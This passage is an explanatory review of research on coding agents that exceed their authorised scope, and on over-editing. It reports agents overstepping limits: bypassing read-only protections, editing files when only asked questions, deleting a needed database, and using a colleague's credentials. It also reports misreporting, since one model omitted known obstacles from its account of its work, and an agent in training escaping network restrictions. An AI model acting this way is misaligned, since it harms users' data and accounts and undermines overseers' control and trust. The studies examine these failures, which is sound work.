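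Qu and colleagues see this as a flaw in benchmarks that state the scope. They want to measure whether an agent can infer unstated limits, as it must when a user writes "tidy this folder". If the prompt lists the limits, the agent can check its actions against them, so a violation rate of zero is weak evidence of good judgement.

The same result is encouraging for people who write prompts, because a short statement of the boundary prevented most of the violations in these scenarios. A user who wants to keep a backup doesn't much care whether the agent inferred this or was told.

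Whether an agent understands a limit or only matches its text matters to the user when the statement is incomplete. If the statement protects .env.old but doesn't mention a second backup in another folder, an agent that understands the rule's purpose would leave both alone, but one that only matches the text might delete the second. The experiment doesn't test a deliberately incomplete statement, so it can't show how Claude Code would behave. It also has no placebo, such as a block of similar length about something else. Some of the effect could come from any mention of consent, regardless of the limits in the block.

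### A much smaller effect in the larger set

In the 500 scenarios, the researchers varied the clarity of the scope together with four other features, including the style of the request and the number of distracting files. Here are the violation rates for Claude Code with two base models:

| Scope in the scenario | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Hint in a file in the folder | 12.2% | 12.2% |
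| Stated explicitly | 11.8% | 10.1% |

The rates are in the expected order, but they differ by only 2.6 and 3.1 points, and neither difference is statistically significant. Qu and colleagues explain that they hand-picked the 76 paired scenarios, so the 17 points are an upper bound from cases where the statement matters most.

The larger set also gives a less precise estimate, because each row of the table covers a different group of about 165 scenarios and the comparison is therefore unpaired. By a rough calculation, the 2.6-point difference for GLM-4.6 is compatible with anything from a harmful effect of 5 points to a benefit of 10. That range includes useful effects, but not one of 17 points.

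When the researchers regenerated the smaller set with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's violation rate without the stated scope was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the scope probably helps, but a developer shouldn't expect it to prevent 17 violations in every 100 runs.

Declared boundaries can also fail outright. In one scenario with an explicit scope, OpenHands, the most cautious of the four products, was cleaning up a folder when it deleted a database file that the company needed for legal compliance and a README file marked "do not delete".

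### How much depends on the product

An agent product surrounds its base model with a system prompt, tools and rules about when to ask the user. To see how much this matters, Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
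| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands had violations in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for the other products. It also completed slightly more tasks than the others. The researchers attribute the difference in violations to OpenHands' design, which normally has it ask the user before continuing, while the other products are more permissive.

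That explanation is doubtful, because the researchers switched off confirmation prompts for the tests, including those in OpenHands. Something else about the product must have made a difference. The researchers kept each product's standard system prompt, so the wording of those prompts could explain some of the gap, but the products' tools also differ.

The highest rate in the table, for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, also needs caution. The paper reports that 8.8% of these runs contained a critical violation. That would be 44 of 500 runs, yet the paper counts only 14 critical violations for this combination. Without this combination, rates for the three permissive products range from 5.4 to 13.5%, still higher than any rate for OpenHands. But the choice of product would no longer matter so much more than the choice of model. Within Codex CLI, for example, switching models changed the rate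 by 8 points.

Two people checked the program's verdicts on 50 runs. They found no violations it had missed, but they rejected 6 of the 25 it had flagged. All six false alarms came from scenarios in which a file changes between the agent's check and its action. In a repeat of the main test with GLM-4.6, these scenarios accounted for 11 of Claude Code's 62 violations and none of OpenHands's, so false alarms probably exaggerate the gap between the two agents somewhat. The checkers could also see the program's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

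### A read-only file, with and without a rule

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested a single explicit rule on three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection and stopped each one partway through. The model under test then took over as the coding agent, while a language model played the user and simulated the computer's responses.

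In one situation, the user asked for a change that required editing a read-only file. The agent got an error when it tried to edit the file. It could have reported this and stopped, but in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, depending on the model, it tried to bypass the protection.

Without further information, an agent can't be sure why a file is read-only. Somebody may have locked it on purpose, or the setting may be a mistake that the user would like fixed. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test on the same 100 sessions with a rule in the project's instructions, which are part of the agent's prompt. The rule prohibited the agent from editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

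With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get round the protection in 100 runs each, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so these results don't show that the first two models would always obey. Still, the drop is much larger than any in OverEager-Gen. One likely reason is that the rule named the exact obstacle the agent was about to meet and made clear what it meant.

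Kimi K3 had noticed the rule in the runs that the researchers describe. In one, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded that it needed to work around it. In another, it broke the rule, reread it, then left the file alone and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit.

A second judge rated how far each run went beyond the user's request, from 1 (not at all) to 10. With the rule, the average fell from 1.75 to 1.15 for Terra and from 1.79 to 1.26 for DeepSeek, but rose from 1.78 to 1.89 for Kimi K3. Kimi's average can rise even if the rule didn't make it less obedient, because the scale assigns a score of about 8 to crossing an explicit constraint and much lower scores to milder oversteps. The same action therefore scores higher once a rule forbids it. If 13 of 100 runs scored 8 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 1.91, close to Kimi's 1.89.

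The experiment doesn't test whether the rule also makes agents refuse ordinary edits. That would require sessions in which the rule is present but the requested change involves only writable files.

### Questions answered with edits

In another situation, the user only asks questions, such as how feasible a feature would be or why the code works a certain way. Kimi K3 still edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek built it and replied that it was "fully feasible". When a user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a design and whether it would cause a duplicate task, the model agreed with the criticism and edited three files.

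The system prompt in these tests already included a general scope limit, instructing the agent to make the smallest change that accomplished the user's request and not to commit or publish code unless asked. Neither instruction covers requests that call for no change. OpenAI's recommended policy does cover requests for an explanation, which the model should handle by reading and reporting. Lim and Neo didn't test such a rule, but their results with the read-only file suggest that it would be worth trying.

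In the remaining situation, the agent has to publish code, but the user's login no longer works. A colleague's credentials are in a nearby file, and agents used them in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. The true tendency may be higher, because some agents never came across the credentials.

In one of these runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted the work under the colleague's name. The simulated user objected, asked the agent not to use her account and asked whether it could withdraw the submission. Withdrawing it required the same account, so the agent used it again. The user's request conflicted with the scope limit in the same message, and the agent followed the request without pointing out the conflict.

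#### How reliable are the judges?

A language model judged whether each run contained the behaviour in question. To check its verdicts, one person reviewed 30 runs, ten for each situation, without seeing the verdicts or knowing which model was being tested. The reviewer agreed with the judge model on all ten credentials runs and on all eight read-only runs that were clear enough to decide.

For the questions, the human and the judge agreed on only 7 of 10 runs. In all three disputed runs, the agent had edited only things that don't affect how the program works, such as comments or documentation. The judge was told to count any edit, and Lim and Neo kept that strict standard. The standard is defensible, since a user who asks a question hasn't authorised edits to the documentation either. But a reader who cares only about changes to working code should discount the figures heavily. After weighting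 the sample to match all the runs, Lim and Neo estimate that the human would have confirmed only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. That would reduce Kimi K3's 31 runs to about 17, though an estimate from ten runs is very rough.

The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also played the user. It comes from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so comparisons between that model and the other two may be biased. None of the models seemed to behave well merely because it had noticed the test. A scan of all 900 runs without the added rule found five in which the model voiced some suspicion and none in which it stated outright that it was being evaluated. (A model may of course notice without writing it down.)

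### What developers and the press report

Lim and Neo quote three companies that recently reported similar behaviour outside controlled tests. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 shows "excessive proactiveness" when it meets minor problems or an ambiguous request, and suspects that training on long tasks is the cause. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 has in rare cases tried to get round restrictions to reach a user's goal. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded the user's authorisation to keep a task running. In one case, it copied access tokens to another machine and restarted a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive.

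Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment in 2025, and a Cursor agent that erased the live database and backup of a company called PocketOS in 2026. Such cases show that the problem is serious, but they can't establish how common it is or whether a written limit would have prevented the damage.

Newer models aren't always better at staying within their limits. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Astra never went beyond the target in the company's own test of difficult and impossible security tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests were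 different, but a perfect score on one test evidently doesn't carry over to every other.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, did worse. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

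The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain said it remains difficult to balance persistence against staying within the permitted scope. Developers face the same trade-off when they write prompts. Asking an agent for a bias towards action, as OpenAI's samples for GPT-6 Astra do, may reduce unnecessary questions but also encourage out-of-scope actions.

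The press accounts don't report violation rates or how the tests expressed the limits. They are evidence that a leading developer considered the problem serious enough to withhold a product, but they don't show whether clearer wording would have helped.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, as quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model had results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. This is a particular problem for scope limits, because a user who doesn't learn that the agent was blocked by a locked file can't decide whether to unlock it.

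### Written limits and enforced limits

Scope limits, like budgets, can be stated in the prompt or enforced by software. For the supply contract, "Do not write to the supplier" is a written limit, which works only if it changes what the model does. Giving the agent no access to email is an enforced limit, which would block the action whatever the model writes, even if it misread the prompt or decided that the supplier wouldn't mind.

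However, enforcement is difficult for the tidy-up request because the agent needs permission to delete files, and permission to delete junk usually covers the backup too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes this as a general weakness. Permissions control which types of action are allowed, but the user may not want every action they allow. None of the survey's access-control papers addresses harmless requests that lead to out-of-scope actions. Software can protect the backup if somebody marks it in advance, but that person has to know that it matters, just as they would to mention it in the prompt.

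The main advantage of a written limit is that it can cover cases nobody listed. For example, "Delete only temporary files, and ask about anything else" applies to a backup that the user has forgotten. The main weakness is that this depends on the agent interpreting the limit sensibly.

Enforced limits can fail too. The read-only setting in Lim and Neo's experiment was a technical restriction, but agents could try to remove it, and without a written rule nearly all of them did. Adding the rule completely stopped two of the three models from trying. A restriction is much stronger if only someone other than the agent can lift it.

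Restrictions may also have gaps. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a hole in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused similar work. It resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

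Lists of forbidden commands are especially easy to bypass. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 1,709 such lists from public projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. An agent tidying a folder would run into these weaknesses less often than the study did, because the study searched for them deliberately. Strict controls, by contrast, burden the user. Another surveyed paper reviewed 290 reports of misuse and found that users often have to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions.

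It makes sense to enforce limits technically where a mistake would be irreversible, for example by keeping backups out of the agent's reach, and to rely on the prompt for limits that depend on what the user wants. The prompt should also tell the agent what to do when it reaches a limit. Lim and Neo's rule banned changes to read-only files but didn't cover tasks that required such a change, which left Kimi K3 with an unfinished job and a reason to look for another way to finish it. In Ozer and Nti's programming tests, the same model stopped cheating completely once the prompt established which instruction had priority and made reporting the conflict an acceptable outcome. A similar fallback instruction for read-only files might be "If the task requires changing a read-only file, leave it unchanged, stop and tell me which file it is". Nobody has yet tested whether this would eliminate the remaining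 13 violations.

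## Do requests for minimal changes keep code edits small?

An instruction to change only what is needed is harder to test than a ban on touching a file. Anyone can check whether a file has changed, but testing the instruction requires first deciding which changes were needed. Suppose a user asks a model to change the notice period in clause 9 of a supply contract from 60 to 90 days. A model that rewrites the whole clause has over-edited. But if another clause mentions the same notice period, two careful readers might disagree about whether the model should change that too.

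The best evidence comes from code, where tests can at least show whether a program still works. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example of a function with a one-line mistake. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and handling for missing values that the task didn't require. The long version and a one-line fix pass the same five tests, so a benchmark that only runs tests scores them equally. But a developer must review much more code in the long version, and each extra line could change something the tests don't cover.

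### Comparing patches with the developers' own

The simplest way to measure an edit's size is to compare the model's patch (the set of changes it submits) with the patch the project's developers wrote for the same problem. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Refine After Generation* for 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. On the tasks it solved, every system changed more lines on average than the developers did, and the median system changed 121.78% more.

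These averages can mislead because they weight every task equally. If a developer changed 2 lines and an agent changed 20, that task counts as 900% more, so a few tiny fixes can dominate the average. Test files and leftover scripts also inflate the figures. The four systems with patches more than 1,000% larger than the developers' were also the four that most often left such files behind. The benchmark stores the developers' tests separately from their fixes, so only the agent's tests count toward patch size.

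### Removing one block at a time

A large patch may consist entirely of useful changes. To find out which ones a patch needs, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, split it into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undo one block, rerun the task's tests, restore the block and move on to the next. A block is needed if the tests fail without it, and the measure is

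necessity = needed blocks / all blocks

Suppose an agent submits a patch with ten blocks. Six change the program, three add tests and one updates the documentation. Undoing any one of five program blocks makes a test fail, but undoing the sixth, an extra input check, does not. If undoing the test and documentation blocks also makes no test fail, the necessity is 5/10, or 0.5.

That score unfairly counts the tests the agent added as unnecessary. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so undoing a change to them can't affect the result. Goel and colleagues therefore rely mainly on *code necessity*, which covers only changes to the program. In the example, code necessity is 5/6, or about 0.83.

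The researchers, who work at Microsoft, analysed 7,660 solved runs by 18 models. These are the results for the 6,728 runs on SWE-bench Verified:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines changed by the median model, relative to developers | 2.33 times as many |
| The same, without test files | 1.09 times as many |
| The same, program code only | 0.86 times as many |
| Average code necessity, agents | 0.887 |
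| Average code necessity, developers | 0.864 |

Agents' patches were much larger, but mostly because of tests (61% of the extra edits) and documentation (13%). Only 21% of the extra edits were unneeded changes to the program, and the rest were comments and formatting.

The added tests had some value. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched programs, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. Some users would welcome such tests, while others who asked for a one-line fix would not. Users can include a scope limit in the prompt to say whether they want them.

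Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. The remaining runs were on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features. On these tasks, 58% of the extra edits were program code, but agents (0.797) still did about as well as developers (0.785).

The averages overstate how lean many patches are, because a patch with a single code block automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches have only one. Among patches with several blocks, developers' patches average 0.729 and agents' about 0.75. But undoing one block at a time can overcount unneeded blocks. If two blocks prevent the same crash, undoing either one does no harm, so both count as unneeded even though the patch needs one of them.

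### Why a stricter check reverses the comparison

Judged by the tests, a third of the developers' own code blocks were unneeded. Developers may write some unnecessary code, but more likely the tests don't cover much of what their code is for. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write short scripts that ran the changed code on more inputs. They ran each script on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' version. If undoing the block changed the program's behaviour, and the developers' version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

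This reclassified 84% of the developers' flagged blocks as necessary, but only 35% of the agents'. Developers' code necessity rose from 0.864 to 0.970 and agents' from 0.887 to 0.925, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

The reversal follows largely from the choice of standard. A developer's block that changes behaviour passes automatically, because the developers' version contains that block, but an agent's block passes only if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developers' code. If an agent's program reports an error for an empty input and the developers' program returns nothing, the agent's block fails, even if the project would have accepted either.

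The researchers also tried a looser check, which counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in any way. Agents were again slightly ahead, by 0.978 to 0.970, but this check also counts blocks that add behaviour nobody requested.

For 1,586 blocks, about a tenth of all the agents' code blocks, the developers' version behaves like the agent's patch with the block removed. These blocks are the best candidates for over-editing, but people haven't yet reviewed them to see how many they would remove.

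### Asking for small edits in single functions

Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by inserting one or two small bugs into each of 400 working functions, which average about ten lines. The smallest fix is known because it just reverses the change, and in half of the functions it affects a single token.

The study's main measure is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known fix, each as a share of the function's length. If the known fix replaces one token in a 100-token function and the model replaces 20, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. When experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, they almost always judged the one with the smaller excess easier to review.

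The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model configurations, the extra words lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, about a third, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. With GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits, and its excess barely changed.

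This is good evidence that the request works, because the models and functions stayed the same and the improvement persisted when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. But about two thirds of the excess remained. The task also suits the instruction. Each function was correct apart from a bug or two, so keeping the original code was a good way to get a working program. The same request could do harm where a proper fix requires restructuring, and this test doesn't include such cases.

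In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also planted bugs, up to four per program in their main test. They measured precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that were necessary. A model that edits ten lines when only two needed editing has a precision of 20%.

On a sample of 500 programs, every model was less precise when the prompt let it debug freely than when the prompt asked for minimal edits. With the free prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 40 points lower, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%.

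Even when asked for minimal edits, no model exceeded 72% precision on the main test of 5,751 programs. GPT-5.1-Codex reached only 40%, although 76% of its repaired programs passed the tests. Chai and colleagues conclude that such prompts are "necessary but insufficient". Models also fixed more of the bugs with this request, according to the paper's scoring. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the scoring can miss a correct fix in a heavily rewritten program.

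More specific wording might help further. Zhu and colleagues examined the 530 working repairs from five models that had the largest excess. About 64% added general checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task afresh instead of repairing the code, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. A developer could rule out each of these specifically, for example with "Do not add input validation", but the researchers tested only the general request to preserve the code.

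### Why the evidence from whole projects looks weaker

Luo and colleagues report that requests for minimal changes hardly affect patch size. They sorted repair systems by what their prompts or documentation revealed about such requests:

| Request for small changes | Average size compared with developers' patches |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 209% larger |
| Implicit | 50% larger |
| None | 191% larger |

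This result is not directly comparable with the experiments on single functions, which it seems to contradict. Zhu and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the model, whereas the systems in this table differ in their models, tools and procedures as well as their prompts. A developer may add an explicit request because a system makes large edits, so large patches could accompany the request even if it helped. If the table showed cause and effect, hinting at small changes would also work far better than asking for them, which is hard to believe. Luo and colleagues describe the analysis as showing association, not causation, although their abstract says that such prompts can hardly reduce patch size.

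An agent working in a whole project also has more room for extra work than a model repairing one function, which can only lengthen that function. The agent can add tests, scripts and documentation, so it could keep all of the existing code, as requested, and still submit a patch several times larger than the developers'.

None of these studies tested the same agent on the same project tasks with and without a request for small changes. Goel and colleagues planned a test of preservation prompts but didn't run it. We therefore don't know how large the effect is in whole projects, and the table above is poor evidence that it is close to zero.

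Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shrink finished patches from four repair systems, giving it the problem description and relevant code along with each patch. SWE-agent's patches went from 691% larger than the developers' to 42% larger, but the number of tasks they solved fell from 333 to 303. Across the four systems, the number of solved tasks fell by 29 to 44, or about 8 to 15%.

Three other methods did worse, losing 49 to 217 solved tasks. One tries to separate the fix from unrelated changes, and the other two come from models trained to make small repairs in single functions. (The paper's abstract gives the range of 49 to 217 for all four methods, but its detailed results show the smaller losses for prompting.)

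Rewriting itself, rather than brevity, may have caused the losses. Any rewrite of a working patch can break it, and the experiment didn't include rewrites that weren't meant to shorten the patch. RECAP, a model that Luo and colleagues trained specifically to shorten patches, reduced the average excess over the developers' patches from 242% to 4%. The number of solved tasks changed by between −4 and +24, depending on the system. A specially trained model can therefore shorten patches without losing many solved tasks.

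### Asking the agent to justify its changes

Telling an agent to remove its debugging code before it submits a patch would probably achieve little. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the steps that produced them, and only 154 came from exploring or debugging. The agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of the fix, so an instruction has to make them question code they meant to keep.

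The researchers tried this after the work was finished. They showed each model the original problem and its complete patch, then asked it to justify every change and drop those it couldn't. (For a few models, a close relative did the audit.) They compared this with a program that undid each block and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. The stricter check decided which blocks were really unneeded:

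| | Model audits the patch | Program removes blocks using tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Share of unneeded code blocks found | 36% | 67% |
| Share of removed code blocks that were unneeded | 66% | 46% |
| Patches still working afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The audit removed 813 unneeded blocks and missed 1,478. It also removed 425 blocks that the check classed as needed, so the reported failure rate of 1.8% seems low. One likely reason it missed so many is that a model can usually write a plausible justification for an extra input check. The audit separated good code from bad to some extent. Among the blocks that the tests didn't require, models dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour missing from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those that matched it.

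The program's 89.1% makes it look safer than it is. It never removes a patch's last code block, so it couldn't alter the code in 1,468 of its 2,495 patches. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027, so it broke about a quarter of the patches it could have shortened.

A developer who uses the audit could ask the agent to list the changes it can't justify and let the user decide whether to keep them. Judging by these results, about a third of the listed code blocks would be needed, so someone should check each one before deleting it.
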